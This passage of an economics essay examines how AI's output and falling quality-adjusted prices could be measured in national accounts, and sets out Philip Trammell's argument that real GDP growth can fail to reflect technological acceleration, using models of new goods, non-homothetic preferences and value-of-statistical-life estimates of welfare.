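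Buyers don't seem to regard all models with the same score as equally good, which weakens the case for following the cheapest one. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, yet made up less than 30% of the tokens people bought. Suppose a closed model costs $10 and an open one with the same score appears at $1. The lowest price for that score falls by 90%, even if most customers keep paying $10 because the closed model is more reliable or works better with their software.

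Benchmark scores are uncertain. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's quality scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated fall in price shrank from 40% to 29% a year, and its uncertainty range then included zero. Zhu also looked at the price of a completed task, which matters more to a buyer than the price of a token, and could not establish that it fell. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because the study had to apply a single measurement of token use, from mid-2026, to all earlier months.

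Korinek and McKelvey also have to assume that AI companies' margins stay the same, because they measure spending by the cost of computing but deflate it with the prices customers pay. If a company accepts a lower profit on each answer, their method records extra output that nobody produced. The possible error is modest. If companies had cut their prices from 1.5 times the cost of computing to exactly that cost in a single year, inference output would have grown 26-fold instead of 39-fold.

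### Do buyers want yesterday's quality?

A constant-quality price index measures how much buyers would save by staying with old models, but many of them move to new ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the quality offered by the best models of 2023 had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 by late 2025. The average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they bought better models. Staying at the frontier has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of achieving record scores on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

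Suppose a company pays $100 for 1,000 answers. A year later, $100 would buy 16,000 answers of the same quality, but the company spends it on 1,000 answers from a better model. Korinek and McKelvey's method counts this as 16 times as much AI. The company's choice shows that it values the better answers at least as much as 16,000 of the old ones. But if it has only 1,000 questions, another 15,000 old answers are worth nothing to it, so the better answers may be worth only slightly more than last year's. Conversable Economist makes the same criticism, that beyond some point extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users.

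Quality matters more for some uses than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming work on OpenRouter halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve and its share of translation doesn't fall at all. A lower price for last year's model saves money for a translator who is happy with it, but matters little to programmers, who mostly want the newest model. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, though, and companies that have built a model into their systems probably switch more slowly.

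### What would this add to US growth?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality improvements in AI could have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Growth in 2025 would then have been about 6% instead of 2.1%. They acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain.

A rough calculation shows where a figure of this size comes from. Spending on AI computing was about 0.3% of GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. The growth in AI output would add about 7 percentage points to 2025 GDP growth if valued at 2024 prices, but only about 0.7 points at 2025 prices. The Fisher index gives just under 4 points.

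Growth would reach the upper bound only if the businesses that buy AI turned all of the extra quality into more or better products for final customers. Suppose a law firm gives the same advice as before but uses 39 times as much AI to do it, for the same money. A quality-adjusted deflator raises the AI company's real output, but it also raises the law firm's real inputs, and the two changes cancel out in real GDP. Real GDP rises only if the firm's clients get more or better advice and statisticians measure the improvement. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on national productivity so far, so actual growth was probably far below the bound.

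### The precedent of computer chips

Official price indexes also missed much of the improvement in computer chips. Suppose a chip costs $100, and a year later its maker releases one that is twice as fast for the same price. A matched-model index records that performance has become cheaper if the maker cuts the old chip to $50, but records no change if the old chip stays at $100. Zhu describes a 2018 study by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel which found that the official index for microprocessors understated how much prices fell once makers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

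Similarly, most closed AI models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, and new versions often cost about as much as the ones they replace. Zhu's main estimate is that an index that tracks the prices of existing models misses 86% of the fall in quality-adjusted prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses that kind of index for software in the consumer price index, without adjusting for quality.

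New products cause a similar error if statisticians are slow to include them. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 estimate that leaving out mobile phones had made official US telephone inflation 2.3 percentage points a year too high.

Chips became so much cheaper that their share of GDP stayed modest, even as the quantity of computing grew very quickly. Korinek and McKelvey accept that errors in measuring computers and the internet were too small to explain the earlier productivity slowdown, and they don't claim that errors in measuring AI have much effect on GDP today.

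### Would AI that replaces labour be different?

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI could replace workers in the future, whereas better chips made workers more productive. People still had to use the chips, which limited how much chips could add to GDP. If AI replaced workers, buyers would compare its price with a person's wage rather than with the price of last year's model. Korinek and McKelvey think the price of AI might then stop falling, so that growth in the quantity of AI would translate more directly into GDP growth.

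The first half of this argument is plausible and consistent with the task-based models in which growth accelerates once few tasks still need people. The second half also requires computing to be scarce or competition to be weak. A lawyer's wage limits what an AI company can charge for legal work, but without one of those conditions, rivals would push prices well below that limit. Competition looks strong at present, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer models from other companies account for about four fifths of the revenue share that a model loses. Scarce computing is more likely, since Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has already raised the price of memory chips.

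The growth figures don't show whether AI will replace labour. Benchmark scores could rise and token prices could fall just as fast even if AI remained a tool that every user had to supervise. To find evidence of replacement, we would have to compare the price of the same finished work when AI does it and when people do it.

### Separate accounts for AI

Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to track AI in a satellite account, a set of statistics on one kind of activity drawn from across the national accounts. The United States already has such accounts for the marine economy, which was 1.8% of GDP in 2022, and for the digital economy, which was 10%. An AI account could report spending, computing capacity and quality-adjusted output without changing GDP.

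They argue that governments need this information to plan taxes. Many governments depend heavily on wage taxes, and a finance ministry that forecasts revenue from conventional statistics could be unprepared if AI replaced many workers. A ministry that wanted to tax AI would also need to know the size of the tax base, but for that it needs the current-dollar figures. A 10% tax on AI GDP would have raised at most about $25 billion in 2025, not $3 trillion.

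Central banks are concerned with the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps an economy at full capacity with stable inflation. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI investment to raise this rate by using up electricity, equipment and skilled labour. They warn that a central bank used to slow growth and low inflation could react too late if AI's growing capacity suddenly began to affect the whole economy. A central bank would learn more about current pressure on prices from spending and shortages than from benchmark scores. Quality-adjusted output would be more useful as an early warning, but only once economists know how it relates to the work AI can take over. The case for tracking spending and computing capacity is therefore stronger than the case for tracking AI GDP.

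Building the account will be hard. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain that the tables behind US GDP are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade but have no category that covers only AI. Statisticians would have to estimate AI's share of chips, software and research, partly from company reports or data they buy from private firms. They also lack official price indexes for AI products. Britain's ONS is developing a similar account and must also decide which country's economy an AI asset belongs to. Arora (2026), the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy within the year.

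## Could technology accelerate without faster real GDP growth?

Better price indexes would make GDP more accurate as AI improves. But in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that real GDP could mislead even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly. Given two possible futures up to 2046, he writes, we should often hope for the one in which GDP grows more slowly.

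### What real consumption measures

Trammell starts with consumption and leaves aside saving, government and trade. Real consumption growth is the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of total spending. If haircuts account for 20% of spending and people get 1% more of them, real consumption rises by 0.2%. A chained index approximates this formula by updating the shares regularly.

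The formula has a clear meaning if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, so that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. A utility function U that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles can then represent these preferences. U only ranks combinations of goods, so doubling it doesn't mean anyone is twice as happy.

People who spend their money as well as they can get the same extra utility from the last dollar they spend on each good. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utilities, and the spending shares are

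σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / (U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ)

where xᵢ is the quantity of good i and Uᵢ is the extra utility from one more unit of it. Because U doubles when all quantities double, the bottom of this fraction equals U itself, by a result called Euler's theorem. It follows that

g = (U₁x₁g₁ + … + Uₙxₙgₙ) / U

Since xᵢgᵢ is how fast the quantity of good i is rising, the numerator is how fast U is rising. Real consumption growth is therefore the growth rate of U. U depends only on what people have now, not on the order in which they got it.

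Under these conditions, better data could in principle fix most familiar problems with GDP. For example, growth in the economy of bread and computing was 10%, 44% or 90% depending on the index. But if people always spend 10% of their money on computing, and statisticians could track prices continuously, the tenfold rise in computing output would multiply real consumption by 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26, or 26% growth. Similarly, perfect GDP-B surveys would solve the problem of free new goods.

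Such corrections can be large. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to read millions of product listings in Sears catalogues. US consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 when measured with existing price indexes, and 39-fold after the researchers adjusted for quality.

### The same goods, but a different GDP

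A hungry person spends a much larger share of their income on food than a billionaire does, so real preferences aren't homothetic. As a result, the growth formula doesn't follow any utility function, and its result depends on the order of events.

Suppose people spend half their money on food and half on concerts. Doubling the quantity of food cuts its share of spending to 20%, because people then have nearly enough, while doubling the number of concerts leaves the shares unchanged. (The utility function ln(concerts) − 1/(2 × food²) has these properties if people start with one unit of food.) Both quantities eventually double:

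| Order | Growth from food | Growth from concerts | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts double first | 26% | 41% | 79% |
| Food doubles first | 26% | 74% | 120% |

People end up with the same goods either way. Concerts add more to growth in the second row because the number of concerts increases when people spend 80% of their money on them instead of 50%. If people always spent half their money on each good, growth would be 100% in either order.

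Suppose that people's consumption of food doubles, then their consumption of concerts doubles, then food halves and finally concerts halve. People consume the same amounts as at the start, but measured real consumption is 23% higher. Repeating the cycle could raise measured consumption to any level.

In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an alternative United States that was identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, but where the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Real GDP could grow by different amounts in the two histories, so Trammell concluded that "real GDP is not a quantity".

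### Food and string quartets

Trammell's first model has two goods, and there is a limit to how much utility each can provide. The utility from a quantity c of one good is

u(c) = ū − (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (θ − 1), with θ greater than 1

where ū is the limit and c̄ makes utility zero when someone has none of the good. With ū = 1 and θ = 2, one unit gives a utility of 0.5, nine units give 0.9 and 99 units give 0.99. Total utility is the sum over both goods.

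At first the economy produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year, so real GDP also grows by 5%. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year once there are more than a handful. As food becomes abundant, extra food adds little to utility, and people shift their spending to music. GDP growth is 3% when they spend half their money on each good, 1.4% when they spend 90% on music, and eventually close to 1%.

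People still have as much food as they would have had without quartets, plus the music. Yet real GDP is lower than it would have been if nobody had invented quartets, and the gap grows without limit. If the quartets then disappeared, people would have exactly what they would have had if quartets had never been invented. But real GDP would fall even further behind, because losing the quartets counts as negative growth.

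GDP can mislead even as a measure of production instead of welfare. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses a version of the model in which workers produce both goods. These workers could all return to producing food at any time, so the economy with the lower GDP can make everything the other one can.

### Goods that become free one after another

In Trammell's second model, every good eventually becomes free, but GDP growth never changes. Goods lie along an endless line, and good n becomes free at time n. Until then, its price equals the number of periods left. A quantity x of any good gives utility 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. Each person spends ¼ in total each period, a figure that keeps the algebra simple.

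People buy each good until the utility of a little more, e^(−x), equals its price, i. (In general the two are only proportional, but with a budget of ¼ they are equal.) They therefore buy

x = −ln i

of each good that has less than one period left, and none of the goods further away. The weight of a good in total spending is 4 × i × x. Its quantity grows at a rate of 1/(i × x), because i falls by one each period.

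| Periods until free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate per period | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 21.7 | 4 |

Each good's weight times its growth is 4, so GDP grows at a constant rate of 4, or 400%, per period. The length of a period is arbitrary. If it is 200 years, GDP grows 2% a year.

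Output of new goods grows quickly but has little weight in real GDP growth, because people buy so few of them. A good's weight rises as it gets cheaper, then falls as people get close to having all they want of it. Its output grows fastest just before it becomes free, but by then people spend almost nothing on it. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* online, so readers spend their money on new books.

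Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) reaches a related result. In a model where a constant number of new goods appears each period, measured GDP can keep growing even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially.

However, a general acceleration in technology would still raise GDP growth in Trammell's second model. If technology moved through the same list of goods ten times as fast, measured growth would be ten times as fast too. The model shows that explosive progress in each good needn't cause explosive GDP growth. For GDP growth not to reflect a general acceleration, AI would also have to change which goods come next or how fast they improve relative to one another.

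### Why GDP works for countries and decades

Historically, GDP is closely related to living standards, which seems to contradict Trammell. He answers with an example in which inventors could create a long list of goods. The quantity of the first good grows by 5% a year, the second by 5/2%, the third by 5/3%, and so on. If they create only the first n goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/n%, so it is 2.5% with two goods and 0.5% with ten, even though people are better off with ten.

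If the only uncertainty is how many goods people will invent, better futures have slower GDP growth. But in any one year, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods that exist then. A recession that cuts all production by 10% lowers both GDP and living standards. Over a century, both rise as people get more of the old goods and invent new ones. Comparisons between countries or decades therefore can't show whether a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth.

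The example depends on output of newer goods growing more slowly, which isn't always true. Semiconductor output, for instance, has grown much faster than output of live music. Trammell gives two reasons why inventing more goods could still slow growth. Researchers have to divide their time among more products, so a team that could improve one good by 5% a year might improve each of five by only 1%. Manufacturers also learn by producing, so they learn slowly while a new good is still expensive and they make little of it.

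Both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they slow GDP growth. Trammell cites the economist James Bessen, who found that as several important categories of goods became abundant, their share of GDP rose and then fell. This finding supports the pattern in the second model, but doesn't establish that the goods AI makes possible will grow slowly.

### Baumol's effect after full automation

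The economist William Baumol observed that people spend a growing share of their money on goods whose productivity rises slowly, which slows overall growth. In the usual argument about AI, these are the goods that only people can make, as in weak-link models. Critics reply that the effect would disappear once machines could make everything.

Trammell argues that new goods could slow GDP growth even if AI automated all production. In a 2025 post, he imagined an economy with one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. An advance in AI then automates all production and also makes a second good possible. Productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year for 14 years, and so does GDP. After that, productivity doubles every year in the first good but stops growing in the second. The first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending by then, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year, compared with 2%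 before automation.

One reader objected that this was basically Baumol's effect, caused by people's preferences rather than by automation or new goods. The reader supposed that both goods are available from the start, and that growth slows when people have enough of the first to want the second. Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year in the first good and 1% in the second, and automation triples both rates just as people switch to the second. GDP growth then falls from 5% towards 3%. But there is no particular reason for the switch to coincide with automation, so the reader thought past growth was a reasonable guide to the future.

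Trammell agreed that the mechanism was Baumol's and changed the post's title to mention new goods. But he argued that the timing might not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates production could also make the new goods possible. With growth of 30% a year, the economy would also soon be so much larger that what people want could change at any point during that growth.

A slowdown can occur without an unusual new good, as in the second model, where all goods give utility in the same way. Trammell offered that model as a counterexample because the reader still thought a slowdown required extreme assumptions, such as a new good that people hardly ever tire of. But the reader was right that the first example relies on such a good, and Trammell said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation.

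### The case for explosive growth

Self-replicating machines are the main reason to expect GDP growth to explode. Here, A is now the number of robots that each robot could build in a year. An economy that invests a fraction s of its output in new robots grows at a rate of sA, ignoring wear, as in the earlier model where machines can do every task. Real GDP grows at that rate too only if preferences are homothetic. Better technology would raise A, so growth would accelerate until robots were reproducing as fast as physically possible.

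Trammell uses octopuses as a guide to that limit, because they can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. At that rate, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow 50,000-fold a year, over a million times today's rate. Trammell thinks the true limit is probably much higher, because an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself, while robots could use a long, specialised supply chain. But octopuses reproduce that fast only with enough food and space, and robots would need enough metal and energy.

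Trammell also considers an argument that doesn't rely on copying. If machines did everything people do, but 100 times as fast, a thousand years of inventions and social changes could happen in ten. He sees two gaps in it. Some research has to happen in sequence, however many machines work on it, and the machines might change what people invent as well as how fast.

Trammell calls both arguments powerful. He also thinks economists are often too quick to reply that there will be "bottlenecks", even when the premise is that machines can do everything. Occupational licensing, for instance, might slow automation for a while, but he expects some jurisdiction would eventually let the machines work.

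### Trammell's odds

Trammell's central guess is that if everything is automated, growth will peak at a million to ten million times today's rate. He is very unsure, and his middle 50% of outcomes runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. The scarce item could be natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, or the human touch. A government could remove some of these limits by banning the sale of the scarce item. If nobody could rent out a beach, beaches would drop out of GDP and growth could explode again, but people would be worse off, just as they would be if the government banned string quartets.

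Combining these estimates gives the chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate:

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

The median forecast is therefore that growth will increase tenfold, to roughly 30% a year. After 25 years at that rate, the economy would be about 700 times as large.

These odds imply a fairly small role for the new-goods effect. The second term in the sum, full automation with growth that never rises more than tenfold, makes up only one sixth of the total probability, and regulation or slow adoption could account for some of that. Trammell expects full automation to speed up GDP growth greatly. His argument is mainly a reason not to conclude from low GDP growth that AI has changed little.

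### Would old prices work better?

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. US real GDP is only about six times as large as in 1960, although a laptop or smartphone would have been extremely expensive then, if it could have been made at all. Wentworth attributes this to calculating real GDP with recent prices, which give very little weight to goods that have become cheap. On this account, GDP growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least, so its steady rise is not evidence that AI progress will be steady.

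Wentworth acknowledges that US statisticians have used chained indexes since 1996 but thinks the conclusion still holds over long periods. Whether it does depends on how people's spending changes as prices fall. If they keep spending 10% of their money on computing, every tenfold increase in computing output adds another 26% to GDP, however cheap computing gets. Growth in a good's output stops adding much to GDP only if people spend a shrinking share of their money on that good, as they do on food in Trammell's first model.

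Wentworth suggests that GDP at 1960 prices would show how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960, though not how much better off people are. Trammell disagrees, arguing that if someone invented a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at old prices could rise enormously, but the world wouldn't look very different.

In a more extreme example from Trammell's 2026 post, someone turns the oceans into orange juice. At $2 a litre, that much juice would be worth about 20 million times the world's yearly output. People on the beach would get free orange juice, but the economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense.

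Economists can partly solve the problem of income-dependent preferences. In *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, Jaravel and Lashkari (2024) measure real consumption as the amount people would have to spend, at fixed prices, to be as well off as they are. If preferences are stable, the order of events no longer affects the result, because each standard of living has a single cost at those prices.

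New goods remain a problem for this method if its fixed prices predate them. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell described an economy that produces only horses. More horses are better up to a point, but no number of them would give someone the life of a middle-class American today, so that standard of living has no finite cost at the horse economy's prices.

### Different measures for different questions

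Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP. He suggests measuring energy consumption to track how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources. He tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's attention to goods is roughly proportional to what they spend on them. GDP's path dependence is less of a problem for this purpose, because the order of events can also affect how dramatic a change feels.

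To measure how well off people are, Trammell prefers a method he developed with the economist Charles Jones. It starts with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million.

How much someone will pay for safety depends on how good they expect the rest of their life to be, W, and on how much utility they get from an extra dollar, m:

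VSL = W / m, so W = VSL × m

Nobody can observe m, but interest rates show how fast it changes. People save until a dollar today is worth as much to them as a dollar plus interest next year. If the interest rate is i and people discount future utility at a rate ρ, then m must grow at a rate of ρ − i. Therefore

growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + ρ − i

The formula uses ordinary dollar figures, so it doesn't require a price index or list of goods. It also includes anything that makes life better, such as new medicines, cleaner air or political freedom. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had an enormous fortune but died of an infection in 1836.

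They applied the formula to the United States, setting ρ at 1% a year. For the interest rate, they used the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point. All figures are yearly averages.

| Period | Growth in VSL | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
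| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

By this calculation, lifetime utility rose about sevenfold between 1940 and 2024, or about fivefold if the VSL grew in line with income. The conventional method, which converts consumption growth into utility with a fixed formula, gives only a rough doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods explain the difference.

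But all of the gain came before 1980. Lifetime utility then fell by about a fifth as personal computers, the internet and smartphones arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new goods drove the increase. The fall could be a measurement error, because the figures up to 1980 come from a single study of wages in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell warns that different methods give such different values that we may not learn much by extending the earlier series to the present.

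The results are also very sensitive to the interest rate. Changing it by one percentage point changes annual utility growth by one point, which compounds to a factor of about 2.3 over 84 years. Trammell and Jones report that if the right rate is four points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

People may also pay more for safety for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. Trammell mentions that they might have stopped believing in heaven, or come to see dangerous jobs as riskier. The formula avoids the theoretical problem with GDP, but economists would need much better data on the VSL and interest rates to detect AI's effects with it.
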